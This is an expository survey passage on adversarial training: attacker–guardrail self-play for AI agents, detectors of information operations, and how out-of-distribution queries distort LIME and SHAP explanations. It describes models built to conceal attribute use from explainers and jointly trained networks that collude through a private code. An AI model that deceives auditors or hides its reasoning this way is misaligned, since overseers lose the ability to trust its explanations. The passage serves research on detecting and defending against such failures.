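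Pahwa and colleagues also trained a guardrail against requests for harmful content, a task where no program can determine the right answer. They used one classifier as the judge during training and a different judge for testing, which makes the result more convincing than if they had reused the training judge. Attack success fell from 36.0% to 4.6%, compared with 8.9% for WildGuard, an existing guardrail.

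*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses a guardrail that approves or rejects each action an AI agent proposes, such as changing a payment, and writes a message when it rejects one. The message can help the agent complete the legitimate task, but an attacker can read it too. After each approved change, a program checks the simulated environment to see whether the attacker's goal or the user's goal has been met. The program ignores claims of success and counts harm even if it is later reversed.

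The attacker and the guardrail both learn by revising written instructions, with no change to any model's weights. Each of the 65 training cases pairs a harmful goal with a legitimate one in the same setting. A separate test without an attacker measures how many legitimate tasks the agent completes, because a guardrail that rejected everything would otherwise look perfect.

### Cycling and forgetting

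A dependable judge doesn't ensure steady progress. The two-number game earlier showed how opponents can go round in circles, and the same can happen with strategies. Suppose an attacker has two strategies, X and Y, and a detector trained against either one forgets the other. The invented success rates are:

| Attack | Detector trained on X | Detector trained on Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 60% |
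| Y | 60% | 10% |

The attacker uses attack X until the detector learns to stop it, then switches to attack Y. The detector retrains on Y and forgets X, so the attacker switches back to X. The detector is no better after a hundred rounds than after one, even though each round of training cuts the current attack's success rate from 60% to 10%.

Pahwa and colleagues report a related failure in which a single attacker and defender settled on one strategy and both stopped learning. The defender's training reward kept rising when the attacker stopped improving, so the reward was useless as a measure of progress. To keep the models learning, they use four attackers and four defenders. Every 50 rounds, they replace the weakest model on each side with a variation on stronger ones, and they favour models whose behaviour differs from the rest. They measure progress against an outside attacker and old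 opponents.

A simpler remedy, called replay, is to save old opponents and train against them as well as the current one. Man and colleagues choose the mixture of opponents by testing every saved attacker against every saved guardrail, which is called cross-play. They then find the mixture of attackers with the highest success rate against the guardrail that resists it best. In the invented table, that is an even mixture of X and Y, which succeeds 35% of the time against either detector. A detector that trains on this mixture can't improve its results by forgetting one of the attacks. Man and colleagues also give every saved opponent a small chance of being chosen.

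### Progress round by round

Man and colleagues alternated four updates to the attacker with four updates to the guardrail, then tested every saved attacker against every saved guardrail. The average success rate across attackers was 51.0% against the original guardrail, 36.5% after one update and 32.7% after two. From then on it stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Man and colleagues deployed the guardrail from the second update.

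These tests used the training cases, so the figures show how training progressed, not how well the guardrail handles new attacks. The later changes are also very small. Three attacker updates raised success against the latest guardrail, by 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 percentage points. One case equals about 1.5 points, so two of those gains amount to a single case each.

Old attackers remained useful even with replay. The attacker from the second update did better against the guardrail from the third update than either of the later attackers did, which a test against only the newest attacker would not have shown.

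On new tasks with the same models as in training, attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time after training against the chosen mixture of opponents and 36.2% after training against only the newest opponent. This suggests that replaying older opponents helps, but each figure comes from a single training run.

In the same experiment, 30.3% of attacks succeeded against an untrained guardrail that gave a fixed refusal message. Training therefore let the guardrail give useful explanations while staying almost as safe as one that explains nothing, and the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack rose from 58.6% to 68.4%. An untrained guardrail that explained its refusals did worse than the trained one on both measures, with 39.3% of attacks succeeding and 60.1% of tasks completed.

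When a stronger model followed the same written instructions, the guardrail cut average attack success across three agents from 78.4% to 14.1%. The choice of model has a large effect, perhaps larger than that of the later rounds of training.

### Using cross-play to order the training

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) uses cross-play to decide what a detector should train on. Information operations are campaigns in which a state or its allies run networks of deceptive accounts. Tian and Rizoiu used 20 campaigns from Twitter's archives, 12 for training and 8 for testing. Their system, IO-AI, trains simulated accounts that decide when and how to post, while a detector reads each account's history and either waits, flags the account or lets it pass.

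Labels come from the source of each account. Every simulated account counts as part of an operation, and the histories of real, unconnected users serve as harmless examples. This requires no judge, but an agent that behaved exactly like an ordinary user would still count as part of an operation.

In some of the games, a penalty keeps the agents' behaviour close to that of real operations. Without the penalty, these agents evaded detection 5 to 8 percentage points more often, but their similarity to the real operations fell from 0.71 to 0.42.

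Tian and Rizoiu set up ten games. Nine pair each of three starting points for the agent with each of three goals, and in the tenth the agent copies archived behaviour. In the nine where the agent learns, it sometimes plays against an old version of the detector. The detector sometimes trains on an old batch of the agent's posts, so its training still covers strategies that the agent has dropped.

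Even so, detectors trained in a single game tend to specialise. The table gives F1 scores (guessing scores about 0.5) against agents that started as plain copies of real accounts, copies trained to attract engagement, or copies trained to evade a fixed detector.

| Detector's training | Plain copies | Trained for engagement | Trained to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
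| Against plain copies | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Against engagement-trained agents | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Against evasion-trained agents | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Against all ten agents, easiest to hardest | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

To produce the detector in the bottom row, Tian and Rizoiu test the agents from all ten games against all ten detectors. An agent's difficulty is the average share of its accounts that the detectors miss. They then train a new detector, starting with the easiest agent and adding harder ones. The earlier agents stay in the mixture, and training favours the agents that the detector currently misses most.

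This detector missed 15% of adaptive agents, compared with 43% for a detector trained only on the archived campaigns. Their false-alarm rates were similar, at 10% and 12%. A detector trained on the same agents in random order missed 22%, so most of the gain came from having many opponents and a smaller part from their order.

A detector trained with simulated opponents had an F1 score of 0.81 on real campaigns by actors absent from the training data, compared with 0.62 for one trained on the archives alone. This is good evidence that simulated opponents can help with detecting real ones. IOHunter, an existing detector that also uses the connections between accounts, scored 0.79 without simulated opponents, and the difference between 0.79 and 0.81 is within the variation between runs.

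The detector might also have learned to recognise the language model that writes the simulated posts. Tian and Rizoiu tested this by removing the detector's text features and, separately, by having the same language model rewrite the ordinary users' posts. Neither change moved any main result by more than 2 percentage points, so the detector relies mostly on behaviour.

In the hardest test, Tian and Rizoiu froze each detector and trained new agents against it for 100 rounds, from all three starting points. In the worst case, the detector trained on the archives missed 81% of accounts, while the one trained on all ten agents missed 23%. The detector trained against evasion-trained agents missed 31% of new agents that started out evasion-trained, but 64% of those that started as plain copies. A longer attack might make any of these detectors miss more accounts, since a frozen detector can't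 adapt.

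## What outliers do to explanations

Training on outliers can change the explanations of a classifier's answers as well as a detector's error rate. A common way to find out why a classifier gave a particular answer is to alter the input and see how the output changes. Many of the altered inputs are out-of-distribution, so the explanation depends on how the classifier handles such inputs, which outlier training changes.

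### Faithful, stable and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the model used to reach its answer. It is stable if small changes to the input change the explanation only a little, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be plausible even if it is unfaithful or the model's answer is wrong.

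Each property can occur without the other two. Suppose a classifier recognises horses from scattered pixels and relies on different pixels when the photograph is slightly brighter. An accurate list of those pixels is faithful, but neither stable nor plausible. A program that highlights the top left corner of every image gives stable explanations, but they are neither faithful nor plausible. A language model trained on human-written reasons might give explanations that are plausible but neither stable nor faithful, such as mentioning the mane in one photograph and the hooves in a nearly identical one when the classifier used neither.

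*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) also uses text generators as an example of something that can be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful. It warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences.

Randomising a model's weights can expose an unfaithful explanation method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a method whose output stays the same after this change explains nothing about the model. For example, a program that outlined the horse in every photograph would look sensible but fail this test.

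Stability isn't always desirable in an explanation. If a tiny change to a text flips the classifier's answer, the classifier has probably started to rely on something else, and a faithful explanation should change too. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) uses this idea to test explanation methods. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) suggests that a method can produce explanations that are both faithful and plausible, although researchers often assume that improving faithfulness reduces plausibility. However, the paper's standard of plausibility was a set of explanations by GPT-4.

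### Why deleting a feature creates an unfamiliar input

Perturbation-based explanations estimate which features matter by changing the input and measuring how the output changes. LIME, a popular method, runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Another, SHAP, estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. In principle, it deletes the features, restores them one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output. "Deleting" a feature usually means replacing it with a fixed value, an average or a blur.

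Suppose every horse in the training photographs wears a saddle and nothing else does. Let $f(h,s)$ be the classifier's probability for "horse", where $h$ is 1 if the photograph shows a horse and $s$ is 1 if it shows a saddle. The data contain only $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, and the classifier gets both right, so $f(1,1)=1$ and $f(0,0)=0$. For a photograph of a saddled horse, the Shapley value of the horse is

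$$\phi_h = \tfrac12\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(1,1)-f(0,1)\big]=\tfrac12\big[1+f(1,0)-f(0,1)\big]$$

The saddle gets the rest, $1-\phi_h$. The explanation therefore depends entirely on the outputs for a horse without a saddle and a saddle without a horse, neither of which occurs in the data:

| What the classifier uses | $f(1,0)$ | $f(0,1)$ | Value of horse | Value of saddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
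| Only the horse | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the saddle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both must be present | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

All four classifiers give the same answers on every training photograph, so an explainer has to query them on unfamiliar inputs to tell them apart. In this idealised case, the values correctly distinguish a classifier that uses only the horse from one that uses only the saddle.

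Painting over the saddle produces a horse with a grey patch, which the classifier has never seen. Suppose the classifier uses only the horse, but the patch cuts its output from 1 to 0.4. The saddle's value then rises from 0 to 0.3, even though the classifier doesn't use it. The explainer can't separate the effect of removing the saddle from the effect of adding the patch. A model can also behave differently on an explainer's queries than on real inputs, by accident or by design.

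### Screening the queries

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, use anomaly detection to protect an auditor who can query a model but can't look inside it. The auditor collects ordinary records and the model's answers to them. For each of the explainer's queries, the method finds the nearest ordinary records and compares two distances: $d_{\text{same}}$, to neighbours with the same answer as the query, and $d_{\text{other}}$, to neighbours with a different answer. The score is

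$$\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{other}}}$$

If neighbours with the same answer are 1 unit away and the others are 3 units away, the score is 0.75. If the model had given the opposite answer, the score would have been 0.25. The score therefore measures how unusual an answer is for its input, not how unusual the input is.

The scores have two uses. The auditor decides whether the model is deceptive by checking, in effect, whether the average score is lower on the explainer's queries than on ordinary records. The method repairs an explanation by discarding queries with very low scores and drawing new ones until the explainer has enough.

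Carmichael and Scheirer tested honest models and models that concealed their use of an attribute such as race or gender, using records about defendants, borrowers and communities. With SHAP, the gap between the scores was at most 0.00 for the honest models and at least 0.12 for the deceptive ones. With LIME, it was at most 0.11 for the honest models and at least 0.12 for the deceptive ones. A threshold could separate the two groups perfectly with either method, but with LIME it would have to fall between 0.11 and 0.12, and a real auditor would have to set it without knowing which models were honest.

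Screening out queries also helped. On the defendants' records, the correlation between LIME's ranking of the features and the features the model used was 0.31 for an honest model. For one of the deceptive models, it was 0.10 before screening and 0.31 after.

Screening can't resolve the saddle example. A photograph of a horse without a saddle is as far from one with both as from one with neither, so its score is ½ whatever the classifier outputs. Screening works when nearby records show what a normal output would be, but there are no such records when two features are always both present or both absent.

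### Recalibrating the answers

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, keep all the queries and correct the model's probabilities instead. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Decker and colleagues found that classifiers are often badly calibrated on the inputs that explainers create.

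They measure the usefulness of a set of features $S$ by how much the classification loss falls when the model sees those features instead of an input with everything deleted. They prove that

$$\text{usefulness of } S = \text{baseline bias} + \text{information about the label} - \text{calibration error}$$

The baseline bias is zero if the model's output with everything deleted matches how common each class is. The information term is the mutual information between the label and the model's output on $S$ alone.

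For example, suppose two classes are equally common and a model that sees only one feature is right 80% of the time. If the model's confidence is 80%, the feature's usefulness is 0.19. If its confidence is 99%, the information is the same, but the calibration error is 0.43 and the usefulness falls to −0.24, so an informative feature appears harmful.

Their remedy, ReCalX, divides the logits by a number called the temperature before computing probabilities. In the earlier ten-class example, a temperature of 2.5 would cut the leading logit's margin from 5 to 2 and the confidence from 94% to 45%. The predicted class stays the same. ReCalX fits a separate temperature for each level of deletion, such as 0–10% or 10–20% of the features, using 200 validation examples, each altered in ten ways per level.

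The table shows the largest calibration error at any level of deletion for four ImageNet classifiers, with deleted regions set to zero:

| Classifier | Uncorrected | One temperature, set on intact images | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Calibrating only on intact images isn't enough, and for the vision transformer it made the error worse.

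ReCalX makes explanations more stable. When Decker and colleagues slightly altered images, the explanations changed less on average with ReCalX for every combination of classifier and explanation method they tested. For LIME on DenseNet121, the average change they measured fell from 1.17 to 0.95.

To test faithfulness, they removed the features that an explanation ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much worse it did. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX and by 24% without it. This shows that ReCalX found features that carry information the remaining features lack, but not necessarily the ones the original model used. In the example, removing the saddle and retraining would not raise the loss even if the original classifier relied entirely on saddles, because the new classifier could use the horse.

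An earlier version of the work, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), compares explanations with the image regions that people consider important. For Shapley values on a DenseNet, the correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240, and the share of positive importance inside the box around the labelled object rose from 36% to 38%. These are gains in plausibility, which can differ from faithfulness. If a classifier recognised horses by the grass around them, a faithful explanation should score badly on both measures.

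Decker and colleagues also prove a limit on how far miscalibration can distort the explanation of a single answer, but the limit is too loose to be useful. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average squared error in the values assigned to the features is at most twice the largest calibration error plus $\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$. For 95% certainty, the last term alone is 4.9, but the squared error can never exceed 4 because Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1.

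Explanations still depend on unfamiliar inputs after recalibration. If half the photographs show horses, the classifier that uses only the horse is right three times in four with one feature deleted, so ReCalX lowers its confidence to 75%. With both deleted, its output becomes ½. The horse's value falls from 1 to ½, and the saddle's correctly stays at 0. But a classifier that uses only the saddle still gets the opposite explanation, although the two classifiers agree on every real photograph.

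### Replacing regions with an adversarial copy

Grey or blurred patches are a particular problem in explanations of deepfake detectors, which are meant to detect subtle traces of manipulation in images of faces. *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris, 2025) therefore replaces regions with parts of an adversarial copy of the same image.

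To make the copy, they start with an image that the detector classifies as fake. They add random noise to it many times, use the detector's outputs to estimate which changes make "real" more likely, and take a small step in that direction. They repeat this until the detector classifies the copy as real or they reach 80 steps. Limits on the changes keep the copy looking almost the same as the original. The explainer then swaps in regions of the copy and measures how much each one changes the detector's output, so every query still looks like an ordinary face.

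Tsigos and colleagues tested four explanation methods on four kinds of fake, with 1,270 images of each kind. They attacked only the three regions that each explanation ranked highest and measured the detector's remaining accuracy, which was 92% to 98% before the attack. A lower figure means that the explanation found regions with more influence on the detector. Each cell shows the result with the usual replacement and then with the adversarial copy:

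| Kind of fake | LIME | SHAP | SOBOL | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 25% → 21% | 45% → 25% | 49% → 38% | 69% → 62% |
| Face2Face | 48% → 39% | 64% → 48% | 51% → 56% | 62% → 78% |
| FaceSwap | 56% → 38% | 54% → 43% | 57% → 51% | 73% → 83% |
| NeuralTextures | 20% → 6% | 34% → 13% | 31% → 15% | 51% → 32% |

LIME and SHAP improved on every kind of fake, but RISE got worse on two. When attacks on only the top one or two regions are included, the adversarial copy lowered the detector's accuracy by a further 10.5 percentage points on average for LIME. It also raised the number of model queries per LIME explanation from 200 to 2,081 and the time per image from 4.4 to 20.8 seconds.

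The test favours the new method because both use the same kind of attack on the same detector. Tsigos and colleagues reply that the explanation alters the whole image, whereas the test alters only the chosen regions. But both look for changes that fool the detector, so the results may partly show where the detector is easy to fool rather than what it normally relies on. The copy is also still out-of-distribution, like any adversarial example, even if it looks familiar.

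### Training on outliers instead

All these defences leave the model's weights unchanged. Researchers can also train the model on inputs like the explainer's queries, so that those queries are no longer unfamiliar. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) does this to improve tests of faithfulness, which also create out-of-distribution images when they remove regions. The researchers trained classifiers on adversarial images and on images altered much as these tests alter them, and also changed the loss function. Different tests then agreed more closely on the quality of explanations. This makes the tests more reliable, but it doesn't prove that they are right.

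Suppose the outliers in the example include unsaddled horses and saddles without horses, and training pushes the output to ½ on both. The formula then gives the horse and the saddle a value of ½ each, whichever one the classifier used before, so two classifiers trained separately would get the same explanation. Training on outliers determines the explanation by determining the outputs it depends on, but it also changes the classifier, which now outputs ½ for unsaddled horses. The new explanation may be faithful to the new classifier, but it doesn't show what the old one used.

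### RATIO's visual counterfactuals

Augustin and colleagues designed RATIO, which trains on the worst inputs near both familiar images and outliers, partly to get better explanations. They explain a classifier with a visual counterfactual, the image within a fixed distance of the original on which the classifier is most confident of a chosen class $t$:

$$x^{(t)} = \underset{z\in[0,1]^d,\;\|x-z\|_2\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\; f_t(z)$$

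Here $x$ is the original image, $f_t$ is the probability of class $t$, and $\epsilon$ is the distance limit. If the classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, the method can show what would change the prediction to "dog" and what would raise the probability of "cat". Augustin and colleagues look for the counterfactual with a 500-step search, which may miss the best image.

With an ordinarily trained classifier, the search for a counterfactual adds noise that looks meaningless to people but makes the classifier very confident in the chosen class. The result is faithful in a narrow sense, because the noise does change the classifier's answer, but it isn't plausible. With a classifier trained to resist small changes to its input, the search has to make larger changes, and recognisable parts of the chosen class often appear.

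On CIFAR-10 test images, RATIO's counterfactuals were very similar to those from ordinary adversarial training, which searches only near familiar images. Both added pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer. Training on outliers therefore adds little to counterfactuals for familiar animals and vehicles, and most of the improvement over an ordinary classifier comes from adversarial training on familiar images. On house numbers, however, RATIO's counterfactuals had fewer artefacts.

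The difference is larger for unfamiliar images. Augustin and colleagues searched for changes to such images that made the classifier more confident in the class it had already chosen. For both classifiers, these changes could add features of that class, but the adversarially trained classifier was overconfident before any strong features appeared, whereas RATIO's confidence tended to be high only afterwards. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, average confidence on unaltered, unfamiliar test images was 55.8% for adversarial training and 33.9% for RATIO. With house numbers as the training data, it was 49.1% and 11.1%, where 10% is the minimum. Augustin and colleagues had first rescaled each classifier's confidence to match its accuracy on familiar images, so a general difference in confidence doesn't explain the gap.

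The evidence for better counterfactuals on unfamiliar images is weaker than it looks from these figures. The images in that demonstration came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that supplied RATIO's training outliers. Augustin and colleagues also compared the counterfactuals by eye, without a score or a study of how well people could use them.

The confidence figures provide some information about the classifier. If confidence is high only when class features are visible, a person who sees high confidence and looks for those features is less likely to be misled. When antlers appear in a counterfactual, they mainly show that it looks plausible. The classifier gives an image with those antlers a high probability of "deer", but this doesn't prove that it used antlers to recognise deer in other photographs. The search changes many pixels together, so a less visible change may have mattered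 more than the antlers. Testing this would require adding or removing the antlers alone, which again means querying the classifier on unfamiliar images.

Some theory supports a real gain in faithfulness. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) takes what it calls a first step towards proving that adversarial robustness can improve the fidelity of input gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The paper also treats stability and correctness as separate properties, so steadier gradients alone wouldn't be evidence of greater faithfulness.

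### Training the explanation against shifts

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) applies adversarial training to the explanation and leaves the model fixed, unlike methods that train a model and its explainer together. The explanation is a simple model, either linear or a set of if-then rules, that imitates the complex one. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer.

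High fidelity on familiar data doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Suppose the classifier uses only the saddle and the explanation is the rule "if there is a horse, answer 'horse'". The classifier and the rule agree on every training photograph, so fidelity is 100%. If horses and saddles each appeared independently in half of all photographs, fidelity would fall to 50%.

Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore choose the explanation $E$ that best matches the model $B$ under the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each input:

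$$\min_E\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\big(E(x+\delta),\,B(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The loss $\ell$ measures disagreement between the classifier and the rule. The set $\Delta$ limits the change to any one feature and the total change, so that the search concentrates on a few features. With a per-feature limit of 1 and a total limit of 2, the search could reverse two yes-or-no features but not three. In the horse example, removing only the saddle makes the classifier output "not a horse" while the rule still predicts "horse", so the search finds the disagreement and training penalises the rule.

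The explanation should still work when the whole distribution shifts, which requires considering only the worst single shift applied to every input. The objective lets each input have its own worst change. This can only make the loss larger, so a low value guarantees good performance under any single shift in $\Delta$. Lakkaraju and colleagues also prove that if the average worst-case error is at most $\epsilon$, a small permitted change to one feature affects the explanation's output and the model's output almost equally, with an average difference of at most $2\epsilon$, which ordinary fidelity does not guarantee.

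For linear explanations, the method, called ROPE, uses the slope of the loss to estimate the worst change, then adjusts the explanation to reduce the error under that change. Rules have no slope, so for them it tries a random sample of changes.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on a neural network that made predictions about defendants on bail, school students or patients. They built each explanation with data from one state, school district or county and tested it in another. The table shows fidelity before and after the move:

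| Explanation | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79% → 64% | 68% → 57% | 81% → 69% |
| SHAP | 76% → 66% | 67% → 59% | 83% → 68% |
| MUSE, a rule-based method | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| ROPE, one linear model | 61% → 59% | 57% → 57% | 70% → 68% |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

The single linear model matched the network almost as often after the move as before, but this is not impressive because it matched on only 57% of students to begin with. The version with several rule sets is more convincing because it was the best in every column both before and after. The comparison omits the same rule sets trained without the worst-case search, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from that search.

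Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested faithfulness more directly, by replacing the network with a linear model whose weights they knew. They built explanations from data in the other location. The distance between the explanation's weights and the true ones was 4.37 for LIME, 4.28 for SHAP and 2.69 for ROPE with one linear model. This is good evidence that training against shifts can make explanations more faithful, though a linear explanation fits a linear model much better than it fits a neural network. ROPE was also more stable when the researchers added a little noise to the data.

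Carmichael and Scheirer's screening discards a model's odd answers as untrustworthy, whereas ROPE requires the explanation to reproduce them. ROPE is better for predicting what an honest model will do after conditions change, because the model will then receive those unusual inputs in actual use. But if the model is deceptive, or its answers on unusual inputs are noise, ROPE will include those answers in the explanation.

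### Evidence from outside images

Adversarial training may make explanations less faithful for data other than images. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, a review of conflicts between desirable properties of AI systems, Cresswell (2025) notes that adversarial training often gives image classifiers features that people find easier to interpret. In other domains, the features that withstand attacks need not match patterns that people can perceive, and Cresswell says that training can then lead to unexplainable behaviour and less faithful explanations. The review cites only one study for this loss of fidelity, on convolutional networks in engineering, so it is better evidence that the loss can occur than that it is common.

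Small experiments suggested that adversarial training improves measured faithfulness in text classifiers. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) tested this on a larger scale and found no easily discernible pattern in how fidelity changed after adversarial training or differed between models. Before adversarial training, successful attacks usually raised the fidelity scores, even though they made the classifier give the wrong answer. The paper concludes that these scores are more useful for studying how attacks change the words a classifier relies on than for measuring how explainable it is.

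## When the explainer and the model are trained together

Perturbation-based explanations depend on how a finished model handles altered inputs. Some systems avoid this by making the explanation part of the model. One network, the selector, reads the whole input and picks out a small part of it. Another, the predictor, receives only that part and gives the answer. The two networks train together to make the answers as accurate as possible, with a limit on how many words the selector may pass on. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced this design for text in 2016.

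The predictor can't use a word it never receives, which is the design's main appeal. But the selector receives every word, and its choice of which words to pass on can itself give the predictor information.

### A code instead of evidence

Suppose every hotel review reads either "We loved the breakfast there" or "We hated the breakfast there", and the selector may pass only one word to the predictor. It could pass "loved" or "hated", but it could also pass "We" for every positive review and "there" for every negative one. The predictor would soon learn which label each word stands for and answer correctly every time. The selector would then be classifying the reviews itself, and the predictor would only be decoding the result. Because both words appear in every review, the selected word would explain nothing about the classification.

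Two jointly trained models can collude, meeting their shared objective through a private code or shortcut. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes such a code and calls the failure degeneration. High accuracy is no evidence against collusion, because the models can predict accurately by using the code.

A review cut down to "We" is also out-of-distribution for a model trained on whole reviews, so that model's output on it would mean little. Training the predictor on the selector's fragments fixes this, but it also lets the selector determine which fragments occur with which labels. "We" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but among the fragments it occurs only with the positive label.

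### How much one pixel can convey

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) limited L2X, a selector–predictor system, to one of the 784 pixels in each image of a handwritten digit. It classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw whole images. The selector could encode the digit in its choice of pixel, because the position of one pixel among 784 can carry 9.6 bits of information and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3.

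To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on random fragments that keep each pixel with a probability of one half. The choice of pixels doesn't depend on the digit, so there is no code to learn. In the hotel example, this predictor would see "We" on its own equally often with both labels, so it would output ½. Their explanation method, REAL-X, trains its predictor the same way and then trains a selector to work with it. BASE-X is a version of REAL-X that trains the two jointly, and INVASE is an earlier system that also trains them jointly.

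| System | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The pixels L2X selects are almost worthless as evidence, since guessing would score about 10%. The exact score is less certain because EVAL-X trains on random selections that nearly always keep between 350 and 434 pixels, so an image reduced to one pixel is out-of-distribution for it too. REAL-X also loses 7 percentage points, although its predictor never trains on the selector's choices and so can't learn a code from them. Its selector may have found fragments that exploit the predictor's errors, much as an adversarial search would.

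In recognising an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, the joint systems were at least 73% accurate with their own predictors but only 52% to 54% accurate with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four systems' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others averaged between 2.29 and 3.57.

A code can also hide part of the evidence. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal troponin result might make a heart scan the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal one might make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector could read the blood test and pass on only the relevant image. The predictor can infer the test result from which image it receives, but the explanation omits troponin. In artificial data with a feature that, like troponin, determines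 which other features matter, the jointly trained systems selected that feature between 24% and 62% of the time, while REAL-X always selected it.

### Checking what the selector leaves out

Yu and colleagues keep the joint training but add an adversary, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. Write $L_{\text{sel}}$ for the predictor's loss on the selected words and $L_{\text{rest}}$ for the complement predictor's loss on the rest. The selector's penalty is

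$$\max\left(0,\; L_{\text{sel}} - L_{\text{rest}} + h\right)$$

where $h$ is the margin by which the leftover words should be less useful. If the selector passes on "We", the leftover words still include "loved", so both losses can be zero and the penalty is $h$. If it passes on "loved", the complement predictor has to guess, its loss is at least 0.69, and the penalty disappears for any $h$ up to that value.

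Their experiments used beer reviews, and the task was to judge the beer's appearance. When they forced the ordinary system to make very short selections, it tended to pick colour words such as "yellow". Most of the reviews begin with a colour, so the networks could use some colours to stand for "positive" and others for "negative". This is only suggestive, because a colour can also be a reason to like or dislike how a beer looks.

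A better test gave the selector the label that another classifier had predicted from the full text. This makes it easier to find relevant words but also easier to use a code. The table shows results when the selector passed on 10% of the words:

| Selector | Accuracy | Selected words that people had marked as relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Ordinary, with complement predictor | 83.5% | 86.5% |
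| Given the predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Given the label, with complement predictor | 86.2% | 85.7% |

Giving the selector the label raised accuracy to nearly that of a classifier that read the full text (87.6%), but made the selected words less relevant. Both effects are what one would expect from collusion. Adding the complement predictor restored most of the relevance and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

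This remedy did not force all the evidence into the selection. In a harder test with only the sentences about appearance, a predictor trained on the unselected words was right 73.6% of the time with the remedy and 85.8% without it. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

The complement predictor looks for evidence the selector has missed. An adversary can also attack the code itself by sending the predictor a misleading fragment. The idea resembles an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited abilities questions a powerful but untrusted prover. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) uses such proofs to test language-model agents and gives an example with graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines.

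The prover claims that two graphs have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one, relabels its points at random and asks which graph it came from. If the claim is true, a strong enough prover can always answer correctly, a property called completeness. If the graphs have the same structure, the prover can only guess, and its chance of passing ten such tests is 1 in 1,024. The verifier is therefore unlikely to accept a false claim, a property called soundness, which here holds against every possible prover.

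*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adapts this to explanations. Arthur is a classifier that sees only a fragment of the input. Merlin picks a fragment to lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana picks one from the same input to lead Arthur to the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which of them picked the fragment and may answer "don't know".

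Suppose Merlin uses the hotel code. Morgana can then send "there" from a positive review, and Arthur will call the review negative. Training teaches Arthur to answer "don't know" to both "We" and "there", so the code stops working. Merlin has to send "loved" or "hated" instead, and Morgana can't find "hated" in a positive review.

The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's fragments. To measure it, take the fragment that Merlin picked from some input, and find the share of all inputs containing that fragment that belong to the same class. The precision of "loved" is 100%, and that of "We" is 50% if the classes are equally common. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the average precision is at least

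$$(1-\epsilon_c)-\frac{r}{(1-\epsilon_c)+r/B}, \qquad \text{where } r=\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}$$

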